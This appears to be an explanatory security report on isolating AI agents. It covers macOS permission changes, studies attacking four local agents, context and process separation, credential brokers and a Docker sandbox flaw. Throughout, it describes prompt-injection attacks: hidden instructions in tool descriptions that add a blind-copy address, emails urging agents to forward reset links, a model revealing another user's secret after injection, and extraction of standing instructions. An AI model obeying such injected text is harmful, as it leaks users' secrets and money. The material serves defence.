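The Mac has gradually adopted more of the phone's restrictions. Since macOS 10.15, according to Apple, apps have needed the user's consent to open certain files. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* explains that in 2026, macOS 27 went further and began blocking apps from opening containers that belong to another developer's apps. The system doesn't prompt the user, which removes the risk that they will hastily approve such a request.

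The same article describes how the change can confuse developers. If an app names an invalid group, the function that finds a shared container returns nothing on iOS, but on the Mac it returns a normal-looking location, and the app fails only when it tries to use it. A developer who expects a prompt may conclude that the prompt is broken, when the fault is the invalid group.

In *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, Tsai relays a report that macOS 27 also extends this protection to the data folders of a hand-picked set of apps that do not use the sandbox. The person who discovered this found that Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, could no longer open the folder where Firefox keeps its user's data. A coding agent started from Terminal would presumably be blocked too.

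Apple also moved the database that records users' privacy choices. Previously, an attacker with Full Disk Access, an overly broad permission to read almost everything on the Mac, could edit that database and so change the rules meant to limit other kinds of access.

### Full Disk Access and AI agents

On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access, citing the dangers of AI agents. According to *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls* (Voorhees, 2026), Apple wanted granting the permission to require "very explicit user action".

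Voorhees thought the concern about agents was well-founded but rejected Apple's suggestion that Full Disk Access exists for backup apps. Only a handful of the apps with that permission on his Mac were for backups. The others included an app launcher, a news reader, Apple's image editor and an American football game. His list shows that the change could affect many ordinary apps, but it also supports Apple's case, since a football game has little need to read almost every file on a computer.

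Apple released the details on 16 November with the second beta, or test version, of macOS 27.3. When an app asks for Full Disk Access, the user can now choose particular folders instead. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes what happens if the user wants to grant everything:

1. The default button is Choose Folders, so the user has to click Bypass System Protections instead.
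2. The user clicks a red OK button for each type of data the app could reach.
3. Only then can the user turn on Full Disk Access, enter a password and confirm the change.

Apple made a similar change to the permission to control other apps. In macOS 27.2, a single switch let an app send email, record the screen and monitor the keyboard, among other things. Hackett (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* that macOS 27.3 splits this switch into two settings, one for assistive technologies and one for automation, called System & App Protection Override. With the automation setting, a user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages. The user can also require an app to ask for permission every time, and the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another.

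Existing permissions stay in effect, so an agent that already has Full Disk Access keeps it until its user revokes it. Developers of backup and assistive apps can apply for an entitlement that gives new users the same experience as before.

With these settings, the programmer could let her assistant open the client's repository and control Mail without letting it read her tax records. But the settings apply to the whole app, so if the assistant were a single app, the repository tool would have the same control over Mail as the mail tool. The assistant could also send messages as her without her mailbox password. Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, points out that an app can reach some protected data indirectly by controlling other apps, so a short list of folders may protect less than it seems to.

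### The dispute over the new settings

Tsai, who develops Mac apps, objects most strongly to the lack of a programming interface. An app cannot tell the system which folders it needs or find out which ones the user has chosen. The developer has to write instructions, and the user has to follow them in System Settings, which takes more steps than before. Apple tells users to contact the app's developer if they do not know what to choose.

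Giving an app access by choosing folders also does not work for every task. C-Command's *DropDMG Manual*, the guide to an app that makes disk images, warns that macOS limits how many folders an app can read this way. Users who want to copy their whole Library folder still need to grant Full Disk Access.

Tsai would also like a read-only option, so that an app could read files without being able to damage them. This would be useful for an agent that only answers questions about a set of documents. It would not stop the agent from sending their contents elsewhere, and Tsai uses a separate program to block most apps from the network.

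The added prompts are especially disruptive for agents that work unattended. Peter Steinberger, a developer whom Tsai quotes, complains that he has a Mac with no data to protect but cannot leave an agent alone on it to build iOS apps. Running an agent on a dedicated computer is a reasonable way to isolate it, and the prompts add work on such a computer without protecting much.

Viticci (2026) argues in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* that the change gives users a new choice. They can still give an agent full access with a few more clicks, or limit it to certain folders if they don't trust the company behind it. Viticci thinks some wary users may now try agents they would otherwise have avoided. He has some sympathy for the complaint that Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, has comparable access without the same steps.

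The new settings will also help only if they work reliably. Tsai still hears from customers whose Macs fail to record the permissions they have granted. Sometimes the only remedy is to turn off System Integrity Protection, which guards the operating system's own files, and then grant every permission again. These users lose a layer of enforcement, at least for a while, to make an ordinary app work.

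The choice of folders is probably worth having despite these problems, because many agents have otherwise had access to everything. Its main weakness is that it leaves the decision to users, as the older Mac keychain's prompts did. Kevin Grant, another developer Tsai quotes, suggests that an app should work out which permissions it needs and present them in terms users can understand. Each of an agent's tools could come with such a list, which the user would have to approve before the tool could run.

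## Deciding which parts of an agent to separate

On an iPhone, the boundaries are between apps, each of which has its own developer, signature and data. An agent has no such built-in divisions, so its developer has to decide which parts to treat as separate apps. The model is the hardest part to place. Researchers have compared it to a user, an app and a piece of code inside an app, and each comparison implies a different place for the permission check.

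### User, app or library

Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user. A phished user may type a harmful command, but the kernel still stops them from overwriting another user's files. In an agent, the orchestrator does the kernel's job by checking every request, and the system has to stay secure whatever the model outputs. This comparison doesn't settle how much the model should be able to do. If the orchestrator carries out the model's requests under the programmer's account, the model has all the ambient authority of a desktop program, though it needs something closer to a guest account.

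If the model is treated as an app, the operating system checks its requests against a list of permissions written beforehand, as iOS does with entitlements. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fits poorly. An app generally does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can choose its permissions and a reviewer can study the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has only a request in ordinary language, and the next request may be quite different. In the paper's example, a user asks a browser agent to comment that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code. On that site, the agent needs only to open the issue and write in the comment box. Nobody could have written that list of permissions before the user made the request. A permanent list for the programmer's assistant would have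 to cover mail, code and payments, so it would allow all the access the assistant already has.

If the model runs as a library, it has all the permissions of its host process, and the only dependable check is at the boundary of that process. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 406 attack tasks run on three agent platforms with five models. Some of the tasks used a malicious plugin, which two of the platforms loaded into their main process as a library. On those two platforms, the plugin attacks succeeded every time with all five models, because the plugin's code never passed through the model. They always failed on the third platform, SeClaw, which does not load such plugins. A model only returns text, but if the orchestrator carries out every request in that text, the model can do as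 much as a plugin.

Li and colleagues offer a fourth comparison, in which the model and its context are the processor and the agent around them is the operating system. A processor executes whatever instructions reach it, so the operating system has to provide the protection. They judge that protection by three criteria from a 1972 report by James Anderson: nothing can bypass the check, the code it restricts cannot alter it, and it is simple enough to verify. A rule in the agent's standing instructions meets none of them. Using a second model as the guard does not fully solve the problem either because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an attacker can still find the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate guard gets wrong.

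The library comparison best describes the assistant's starting design, which runs as a single process. The user comparison is more useful for redesigning it, because it assumes the model will sometimes make harmful requests and puts the check on those requests outside the model. The app comparison suits the tools, since each has a fixed job, known code and one credential.

### Four agents tested as operating systems

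Pirch and colleagues extend their comparison to the rest of the agent:

| Part of the agent | Counterpart in an operating system |
|---|---|
| Model | Untrusted user |
| Orchestrator | Kernel |
| Tools | System calls |
| Skills | Programs |
| Context | Memory |
| Files | Disk storage |
| Gateway (receives and sends messages) | Network interface |
| Timed jobs | Scheduler |

A skill is a written description of how to do a job with the available tools, sometimes with programs attached. An attacker can publish skills on the public marketplaces where people download them.

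The team tested four agents that run on a user's own machine, connect to messaging accounts and accept skills from strangers. Each was the most popular project of its type on GitHub. OpenClaw, the original, is designed to do as much as possible. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite that runs many of its tools in sandboxes. Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code to make it easier to review. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, puts OpenClaw in a container and filters its network traffic. The team mostly kept the default settings but turned on Nanobot's optional sandbox because the project recommends it.

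The attacker in these tests could send the agent messages or supply a skill, file or web page for the agent to use. They knew the agent's source code and default settings but had no direct access to the computer. The team assumed the attacker could make the model output anything. The team tried 16 attacks on each agent, resetting a virtual machine before every run, and used monitoring software in the kernel to check whether each attack worked. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

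| What the attacks tested | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tool calls and downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of logs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total successful | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

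IronClaw did worse than its total suggests. Four of the attacks did not apply to it, mostly because it lacks the features they exploit, and it failed 7 of the remaining 12 tests, compared with 7 of 15 for Nanobot.

The sandboxes kept attackers away from the agent's program files, secrets in its environment and a password in the user's home folder. They failed in two cases, where small mistakes let an attacker change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's standing instructions.

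Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user told the agent a secret, and a second user asked for it and got it. In the other, the attacker had the agent send a message to someone who had never contacted it. A sandbox around the whole agent cannot prevent either attack, because both users' data is inside the sandbox and the agent needs to be able to send messages.

Pirch and colleagues trace many of these failures to the agents' structure. All four agents mix trusted and untrusted text in one context, so one tool's output can affect how the agent uses the next tool. They also check file access at the same privilege level at which they process input, so an attacker who takes control of the input-processing code can get around the file check. On an iPhone, by contrast, an app that an attacker controls still has to send its keychain requests to securityd, which runs in a separate process.

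The main tests used a single model, Qwen3.5, so the team repeated them on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. Six of the seven successful attacks on IronClaw still worked with GPT-5.5, and the four that its sandbox had blocked failed with every model. On OpenClaw, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked with GPT-5.5. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model hardly affects a substantial part of the attacks, which is true of IronClaw but understates the difference on OpenClaw. Where the software enforced few restrictions, the outcome depended heavily on whether the model refused. An attacker could probably overcome some of those refusals, since the team did little to adapt its attacks to each model. On IronClaw, Gemini 2.5 Pro at first refused to reveal another user's secret but revealed it after a simple prompt injection.

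According to the paper, agents could adopt sandboxing and network filtering now, but other protections need adapting. None of the four agents had an equivalent of process isolation, which for an agent would mean giving each tool call its own limited context with explicit inputs and outputs. Permissions like those of phone apps could work for skills and tools, but users who face too many prompts tend to approve everything. Processors can mark part of memory as data so that nothing in it can run as code, but a model's context has no dependable equivalent.

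Niu and colleagues found less benefit from NemoClaw. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time on NemoClaw and 53.5% on OpenClaw. The two studies' results probably differ because Niu and colleagues planted their secrets in the agent's workspace, where the agent could read them while working, whereas some of the other study's secrets were outside the container.

### Five places to draw a boundary

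A developer can divide an agent by tool, supplier, task, data source or model context, or by a combination of these. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, describes a similar choice of whether to create a separate sandbox for each skill, session or level of trust. None of the five boundaries stops the false invoice, but they differ in which other attacks they stop.

Giving each tool its own process keeps an attacker who exploits the PDF library away from the payment key. It does not prevent harm from tools that are safe separately but not together. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) points out that a tool server can check each tool's inputs and still allow unsafe behavior when the tools exchange files or share a context. For example, *AgenticOS* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to read internal data, summarize it and write a report, and that leaks the data using only those permissions.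 A tool's process can also mix data from different jobs. According to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), a local tool server usually starts once and runs for the whole session, so the same process receives the inputs of every call. The slowdown from isolation seems tolerable. IsolateGPT, a research system that isolates an agent's add-ons as if they were separate apps, added less than 30% to the running time of most queries tested, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

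Dividing tools by supplier follows Apple's rule that only apps from one team can share keychain items. All of a supplier's tools run in one sandbox, so a malicious calendar add-on cannot read the password of another supplier's mail tool. This takes fewer processes, but a bug in one tool exposes everything else from that supplier. Dividing by supplier also fails against an attack that *MCP-38* (2026) calls cross-server tool shadowing. The malicious add-on's description contains a hidden instruction, such as to blind-copy a certain address whenever the agent sends mail. The model reads the description and later adds the address when it calls the legitimate mail tool. The add-on never contacts the mail tool, so a boundary between the two does not stop the attack.

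Dividing by task means starting each task in a fresh environment. Zhou and colleagues describe coding agents that do this, giving every task a cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files and its own network limits. A hidden instruction in Monday's mail then should not affect Tuesday's payments, although it can if the agent keeps notes. In all three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, text the agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's context in the next session. Permissions can also last for just one task. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), a model proposes short-lived permissions based partly on the user's request, and ordinary code checks them before any action takes effect.

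The drawback of this boundary is lost context. Suppose the user in the GitLab example next asks for a summary of issue 745. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the agent could erase its context and work out new permissions. This would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned from the first task.

Web browsers already separate data by source, and Google has extended this separation to Chrome's agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a component that decides, for each task, which sites the agent can read and which it can also click or type on. The component does not receive untrusted web content, so a malicious page cannot directly cause it to add the user's bank to those sites. If the task requires a shopping site, a malicious review there would still reach the model. Google's simpler first version kept only the list of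 sites on which the agent could both read and act.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a general rule for this kind of boundary. An agent may send information only if a list of permitted flows includes every pairing of a source of that information with a destination. For instance, if one user's budget may not go to another user, the agent cannot send the second user any message based on it. This rule would block the theft of another user's secret that succeeded on all four of the agents above. The design in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), which keeps a separate context, memory and set of records for each user, should block it too. The rule is difficult to apply because once a model has read several documents, its next sentence could depend on any of them. If the system counts them all as sources, it will block a lot of ordinary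 work, but if it counts too few, it will miss leaks.

The last option is to keep untrusted text out of the context that chooses actions. In *AgentSys* (2026), the main model declares which fields it expects before it calls a tool. A short-lived worker model reads the tool's raw output and fills in the fields, and the main model receives only the result, after a format check. An email that tells the assistant to forward password-reset links would reach only the worker, but a false account number in the expected field would still reach the main model. This boundary can also make the agent less useful, because the main model may need details that no field covers. *Twin Agent* (2026) reports that such designs often perform worse or require developers to build a workflow for each type of task.

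Some evidence suggests that separating contexts helps. Niu and colleagues found that the attack success rate was 14 percentage points lower on SeClaw than on OpenClaw in the two categories that SeClaw's context isolation is meant to address. But SeClaw differs from OpenClaw in many other ways, so the isolation may not account for the whole difference.

### How one model can be two parties

The worker and the main model in such a design may be the same model, with the same weights (the numbers set during training). They can still be separated because the weights do not change while the model is in use. Each output depends on the weights and the context, so text in one context cannot affect the model's output in another unless software copies it across. Similarly, two processes can run the same program code without being able to read each other's private memory.

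*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes how a developer can enforce this. One model directs several specialist models, and the software starts each call to a specialist with a fresh context whose only user message is the one the directing model wrote for that call. The context includes the original request and the other specialists' outputs only if the directing model pastes them in. The drawback is that the directing models tended to break harmful jobs into narrow pieces, and a specialist that receives only one piece has little chance of recognizing the purpose of the whole.

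Chrome gives its second model, the User Alignment Critic, the opposite view. The critic is built with Gemini and checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so according to Parker, a web page cannot poison it directly. A page could still influence it indirectly by misleading the main model into proposing an action that sounds reasonable. Li and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in two coding agents, where the model that approves actions receives text written by the agent it is checking. They did not test whether an attacker could use this to get a harmful action approved.

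Because the contexts share the same model weights, a prompt injection that works in one will probably work in another if it reaches it. A separate context also does not narrow permissions. Li and colleagues tested sub-agents, which a coding agent starts to handle part of a job. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. The developer has to reduce the permissions separately.

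### When to use a separate process

In *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (October 2026), Yu, Rabhi and colleagues divide the work of a business's agent into ten responsibilities, such as coordinating steps, calling the model and carrying out actions. They recommend physically separating parts that need different credentials, levels of trust or scaling, or that change at different rates. Other parts can run together as long as it remains clear which part makes each decision. But a division within one process only organizes the code. It becomes a security boundary when the parts also have separate credentials and privileges, and one can fail without taking down the others.

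To try out the architecture, Yu and colleagues built an agent that answers questions about the carbon emissions of investment portfolios, with each component in its own container. One question asked for the carbon intensity of a portfolio of four semiconductor companies and which of them contributed most. Answering it took 27 messages between components, eight of which were requests and replies for the four companies' figures. The seven questions they tried took between 5 and 41 messages, and requests finished in under a minute. They did not build an undivided version for comparison, so they did not measure how much time the separation adds. In a single process, ordinary function calls would replace many of the messages.

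The separation did let the system enforce a rule that the model could not override. When a proposed trade broke the fund's limits, the component responsible for trades put it on hold and accepted approval only from a compliance officer. The model could request the trade but had no way to approve it, and the component refused approval from the portfolio manager and from the person who had submitted the trade.

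### Dividing the assistant

Applied to the freelance programmer's assistant, these criteria suggest seven parts instead of five:

| Part | Credential | Main reason to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | None | It reads strangers' text and needs different hardware |
| Orchestrator | None | It checks requests, so the other parts must not be able to alter it |
| Mail tool | Mailbox password | It has its own credential |
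| PDF reader | None | It opens files from strangers |
| Repository tool | Repository access token | It has its own credential |
| Test runner | None | It runs whatever code is in the repository |
| Payment tool | Payment key | It has its own credential and can spend money |

Each part needs its own sandbox as well as its own process, because a process boundary alone would not protect its files.

The model's process only receives and returns text, so it needs no access to the network or the programmer's files. If the model runs on a provider's servers, this separation already exists, though the provider then receives everything in the context. Separating the orchestrator from the tools prevents an attacker who controls the mail tool from switching off the checks on payments.

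The PDF reader and the test runner are new. The PDF library needs only the attachment, so it can run outside the mail tool, in a process that has no credentials or network access and exits after extracting the text. This precaution seems uncommon, since Li and colleagues saw no separate process for untrusted files in the coding agents they tested.

The test runner is separate from the repository tool for a similar reason. The tests need only a copy of the code, so they run in a fresh sandbox that has no credentials and cannot connect to the internet. If some of the client's tests need a connection, the programmer can allow particular addresses, but a malicious test could then use them to send out the client's code.

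The mail tool's functions for fetching, searching and sending stay in one process. They come from the same supplier, change at the same time and use the same password, so splitting them would put a copy of the password in each process and require more communication between processes, while adding little protection.

The programmer also needs to divide the contexts. Work on the client's code gets its own context, and the orchestrator gives that context access only to the repository tool and the test runner, so a hidden instruction in the code cannot lead to a payment. For invoices, one context reads the mail and returns the supplier's name, the amount, the account number and the due date. A second context receives those four values and proposes the payment. An instruction elsewhere in the email does not reach the second context as long as the orchestrator rejects anything that does not fit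 the four fields.

The attacker's account number does fit, so the payment tool would still send the money unless something compared the number with the supplier's known details. The orchestrator also remains a valuable target. It holds none of the three credentials, but an attacker who controls it can ask each tool to use its own credential.

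## Storing credentials where the model cannot read them

In the divided assistant, each tool keeps its own credential, but a developer could store a credential in several other places. The choice affects each part's read reach, which is the set of secrets it could copy, and its use reach, which is the set of secrets it could use, either directly or by asking another part.

The difference matters most after an attack. An attacker who has copied a credential can use it until the programmer revokes it, but one who can only mislead the assistant into using it loses that ability when the assistant stops.

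The options below are ordered from least to most separation. The last is a type of credential rather than a storage location, so a developer can combine it with any of the others.

| Where the secret is | Who can read it | Who can cause its use | What an injected instruction could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The model and anyone who receives its text | Anyone who has read it | Send the secret out in an ordinary message |
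| Environment variable or file | Any code in the process, or any program that can open the file | The same code or programs | Run a command that reads the secret and sends it out |
| Orchestrator's keychain items | The orchestrator, including its libraries | Any part whose requests the orchestrator carries out | Misuse every credential, or copy them all by getting code into the orchestrator |
| Separate process for each tool | That tool | Any part that can call the tool | Misuse the tools the model can call, or copy one credential through a bug in its tool |
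| Credential broker | The broker | Any code that can send requests through it | Misuse credentials at approved destinations |
| Short-lived token for one service and task | Whichever part holds it | That part and any part that can call it | Misuse or copy one token until it expires |

### The context, the environment and files

A developer might paste a key into the agent's standing instructions so that the model can include it in requests. The model can then repeat the key in any email or web request it writes. The key also goes to the company that runs the model and into the session's records. For the hosted agents described in Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, those records persist until the customer deletes them. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reports that most deployments still pass credentials through the agent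 when it calls tools.

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts. Putting the key there keeps it out of the model's context until something prints it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which the orchestrator, the credentials and the code Claude wrote were all in one container, so a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". With the stolen tokens, an attacker could start new sessions without the original's restrictions and assign them work.

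A file has much the same weakness. Docker's sandboxes for coding agents normally keep credentials in the operating system's keychain, but on Linux machines without one they use a file that only the user's account can open. Docker's *Manage credentials* warns that any process able to read the file can retrieve the secrets, and on a desktop that includes most programs the user runs. Typing a secret into a command is no better, because the shell saves it in its history and other programs running as the same user can see it.

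Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) nevertheless recommends that tool servers running as local programs take their credentials from environment variables instead of using the protocol's own authorization system. This can be reasonably safe if the orchestrator starts each server in its own sandbox with only the variable it needs. If the servers all inherit the same environment, the mail tool can read the payment key.

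*MCP's identity crisis* (peteski22, 2025) attributes part of this problem to the protocol. The version at the time had no standard way for a tool server to log in to the service behind it, and the security guidance forbade the server from forwarding the token it had received. According to this account, even official servers could not follow the recommended practice.

### The orchestrator's keychain items

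If the programmer moves the three credentials from the settings file to a keychain, other programs can no longer get them just by opening a file. Microsoft's *macOS Platform APIs*, a set of design notes for an agent called Entrabot, shows how this could work on a Mac. The agent runs as a background process with its own code signature. It stores its access tokens, private key and the refresh tokens it uses to get new access tokens in the user's login keychain.

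The signature lets macOS distinguish the agent from the user's other programs when it requests keychain items or permission for actions such as controlling another app. The user can therefore revoke the agent's permissions without affecting the terminal or code editor. But the signature covers the whole process, so if the assistant's orchestrator held all three credentials this way, its libraries could read them too.

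Microsoft also recommends against putting the Entrabot agent in Apple's sandbox, because an agent often needs to read project files and a sandboxed one would need separate access to each location. The notes add that a sandboxed app can use only its own keychain items, while an unsandboxed agent can use anything in the login keychain that the user has authorized. Running unsandboxed makes the agent easier to build but lets it read more than its job requires. A developer could avoid this tradeoff by sandboxing the process that holds the tokens and leaving file access to a separate tool.

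The identity check applies to the program that makes the request, which may not be the agent itself. For agents written in Python, Microsoft recommends the `keyring` library and also shows how to use Apple's `security` command from a script. In those cases, the program identified may be the Python interpreter or the `security` command. Another script that uses the same interpreter could then have the same access, and a model that can run shell commands could run `security` itself.

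The agent in Microsoft's sample code also accepts connections from every process and offers them a function that returns a stored token. If a developer used the sample unchanged, a program that the keychain would refuse could request the token from the agent instead. Xing and colleagues found this weakness in channels between apps. The agent could prevent this by checking each caller's code signature before replying.

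### A container for each tool

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that separates the tools from the process that calls the model. Each running agent has a main container and a separate container, called a sidecar, for each of its MCP servers. The containers do not share files or processes. Agyn puts each secret only in the container that needs it, which is usually a sidecar and never the main container. For example, an attacker who took control of a mail server could not read the key for a payment server, and neither could the process that calls the model.

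The containers share a loopback interface, the internal network connection that programs on one machine use to reach each other. A compromised mail server could therefore presumably send requests to the payment server. Unless the payment server checked which program sent a request, the mail server could use the payment key without being able to read it.

Agyn also gives each running agent a new cryptographic identity, which other services on the platform check before they accept a request. Administrators write rules for which services each agent can contact. Agyn stops an agent after it has been idle for five minutes (the default) and deletes its identity, but keeps its files and conversation for next time.

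Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials. The design probably prevents it from leaking secrets that stay in the sidecars, but a tool server could still return its secret by mistake, for example in an error message that quotes the failed request. The paper doesn't report any attacks on the platform. Its evaluation compares Agyn with four competing platforms on a list of features, and only Agyn has them all. The list uses the same symbol for partial and unknown support, so it is weak evidence that the other platforms are less secure.

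### How a request passes through a credential broker

A tool that holds its own secret can leak it through a bug. A credential broker is a separate component that holds secrets and adds them to outgoing requests, so neither the model nor the tool needs them. Anthropic and Docker use brokers for agents that run code written by a model.

Suppose the programmer asks her assistant to open a pull request, a proposal to merge some changes into her client's code. The repository is at `code.example.com`. With a broker that uses placeholders, the request would go as follows:

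1. The model returns a tool call that contains the name of the branch and a title for the pull request.
2. The orchestrator checks that this context can use the repository tool, then passes on the call.
3. The repository tool writes a web request, with a meaningless placeholder where the access token should be.
4. The request leaves the tool's sandbox through the broker, which is the only way out. The broker identifies the caller by the sandbox the request came from, since a name inside the request could be false.
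5. The broker finds the secret that matches the placeholder. It checks that this caller can use the secret and that the request is going to `code.example.com`.
6. The broker replaces the placeholder with the token and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
7. The server opens the pull request and replies. The broker removes any credentials from the reply and passes the rest to the tool.
8. The tool returns the pull request's number, and the orchestrator adds it to the context.

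On the programmer's side, only the broker has the token in readable form. But the broker has to decrypt an encrypted request to change it, so it can also read everything else the tool sends and receives. Like securityd, it needs protection from the programs it serves.

Docker's broker runs on the user's own computer, outside the sandbox. For most services, it overwrites the authentication header, the part of a web request that usually carries the key, in any request to the service's approved domains, whether or not the request contains a placeholder. Every program in the sandbox therefore has ambient authority, meaning it can use the key without selecting it. With Anthropic's placeholders, a program has to select a credential, but a malicious program in the same sandbox can find the placeholder and include it in a request. Neither design would stop a malicious test from using the repository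 token if the tests ran in the repository tool's sandbox.

Removing secrets from replies is harder than adding them to requests. Anthropic's broker changes only outgoing requests, so if a program exchanges its stored secret for a session token, the new token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic therefore advises customers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token. Docker can handle logins outside the sandbox for several well-known agents, but if a third-party agent logs in inside the sandbox, the real token stays there.

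### Anthropic's hosted agents

As of late 2026, Anthropic's Managed Agents service, still in beta, stores credentials in vaults, usually one for each of a customer's users. Once a secret is saved, Anthropic's interface never returns it. A stored credential can reach an outside service by two main routes.

For MCP tools, the orchestrator sends the call and a session token to a proxy, which gets the matching credential from the vault and contacts the service. Anthropic designed this so that the orchestrator never has the credentials. A compromised orchestrator would therefore do less damage, though it could still make requests through the proxy. For command-line programs, the sandbox contains a placeholder in place of the real key. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the real key is added at the network boundary, on requests to domains the customer has allowed.

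For code repositories, Anthropic instead uses the repository's access token to copy the code into the sandbox at the start, and sets up Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, to send changes back. The company reports that the agent never handles the token, but does not explain where the token is kept after setup. This matters because Git can keep credentials in an ordinary configuration file, which code in the sandbox could read.

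Separating the orchestrator from the sandbox also made the service faster. Previously, every session waited for a container to start, even if it never ran any code. After the change, the median wait for the model's first output fell by roughly 60%. A desktop assistant might not gain as much, because the speedup came from starting fewer containers.

The vault separates users from each other, but it does not separate the parts of one user's agent. When several agents work together in a session, the vault's credentials apply to all of them, and any agent whose own settings include the matching tool server can log in with them. A customer who wants only one agent to use a payment service therefore has to leave that service's tool server out of the other agents' settings.

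### Why the broker must check the destination

When an app reads a keychain item, securityd returns the secret to that app, so checking the caller also checks the recipient. A broker takes a request from one party and sends the secret to another, so it has to check both. If it checked only the caller, a misled repository tool could address its request to the attacker's server, and the broker would send the token there.

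A flaw in Docker Sandboxes shows what can happen without this check. Docker lets people install third-party kits, which are packaged agent configurations, and asks them to approve the domains where a kit can send each credential. According to Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the software recorded these approvals but the broker did not enforce them for third-party kits. A kit could keep an existing approval while changing the destination, and the broker would then send the real key to an attacker.

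The sandbox was not breached, and the agent inside it never had the key. The researcher who found the flaw explains in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* that a developer could approve a harmless version of a kit and a later update could then steal the key. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that 13 services were affected, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, and that the security logs did not record the broker adding a key to the request.

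The flaw appeared in version 0.43.0, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. Its severity score was a moderate 5.6 out of 10. An attack required the developer to have approved the service and then launched the altered kit, but someone who uses a kit every day would do both in normal use. SC Media advises users to upgrade, review their past approvals and replace their keys if they notice suspicious activity.

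Earlier that month, Docker (2026) had fixed a related weakness. Users can set up custom secrets for services Docker does not support directly, and the broker previously filled in these secrets even when they had no list of allowed destinations. Since version 0.51.0, it has required a list. Anthropic recommends such a list but lets customers choose "unrestricted" for programs whose destinations they cannot predict. That setting removes much of the broker's value, because a misled agent could then have the secret sent almost anywhere.

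The list also needs to be narrow. Docker allows wildcards, so a user can approve every address under `example.com` at once. This is risky if the service lets customers run sites there, because an attacker could become a customer and get an approved address.

A secret can leak even if it is sent only to approved sites. Anthropic's broker can replace placeholders with the real key in a request's headers, its body or both. The body often includes text the agent has been working with, so an injected instruction could lead the model to put the placeholder in a public comment on an approved site, where the broker would replace it with the real key. Limiting the broker to headers prevents this and suits most services. But if a developer doesn't specify the setting when saving a credential, Anthropic turns on both, so leaving out the option exposes the secret more, as it does with the keychain's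 default group.

### Tokens limited to one service and task

A broker protects a secret from being copied, but some secrets will leak anyway. Developers can reduce the damage by using tokens that work for only one service, permit only certain actions and expire soon.

MCP's rules for remote tool servers are based on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without the account's password. When the orchestrator requests an access token, it must name the server the token is for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each server to reject tokens issued for any other server and forbids it from forwarding the token it receives to another service. To contact another service, the server uses a separate token issued for that purpose.

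Suppose different companies ran the mail and repository tools as remote servers. Without these rules, a dishonest mail company could take the token it received from the assistant and try it on the repository server. The rules would make the repository server refuse that token because it names the mail server as its intended recipient. Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* forbids token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token without checking whom it was for and sends it on.

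A keychain item's access group determines which apps can read the secret but has no effect after an app has copied it. Each of these tokens names the server where it works, and that restriction still applies after a theft. A thief can still use the token at that server, because the server accepts it from anyone who presents it.

The rules leave several gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP, local servers are exempt, and naming the server helps only if the service that issues the tokens supports it. The specification recommends short-lived tokens but sets no maximum lifetime. An automated attack may take only seconds, so even a ten-minute expiry mainly prevents later misuse.

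Permissions can also build up. A client should begin by requesting only the permissions it needs, which OAuth calls scopes. Under the Model Context Protocol, if a later action needs more, the client should request the new scopes together with all the earlier ones, so that it keeps access it may need again. An agent that first reads files and later edits them therefore ends up with a token for both. To limit a token to one task, the developer has to discard it when the task ends and request a new one for the next task.

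Anthropic keeps the longer-lived refresh token, which is used to get new access tokens, in the vault and sends it only to an address the customer sets when saving the credential. Nobody can change that address afterwards, so an attacker cannot redirect the refresh token the way a kit could redirect keys in Docker's sandboxes.

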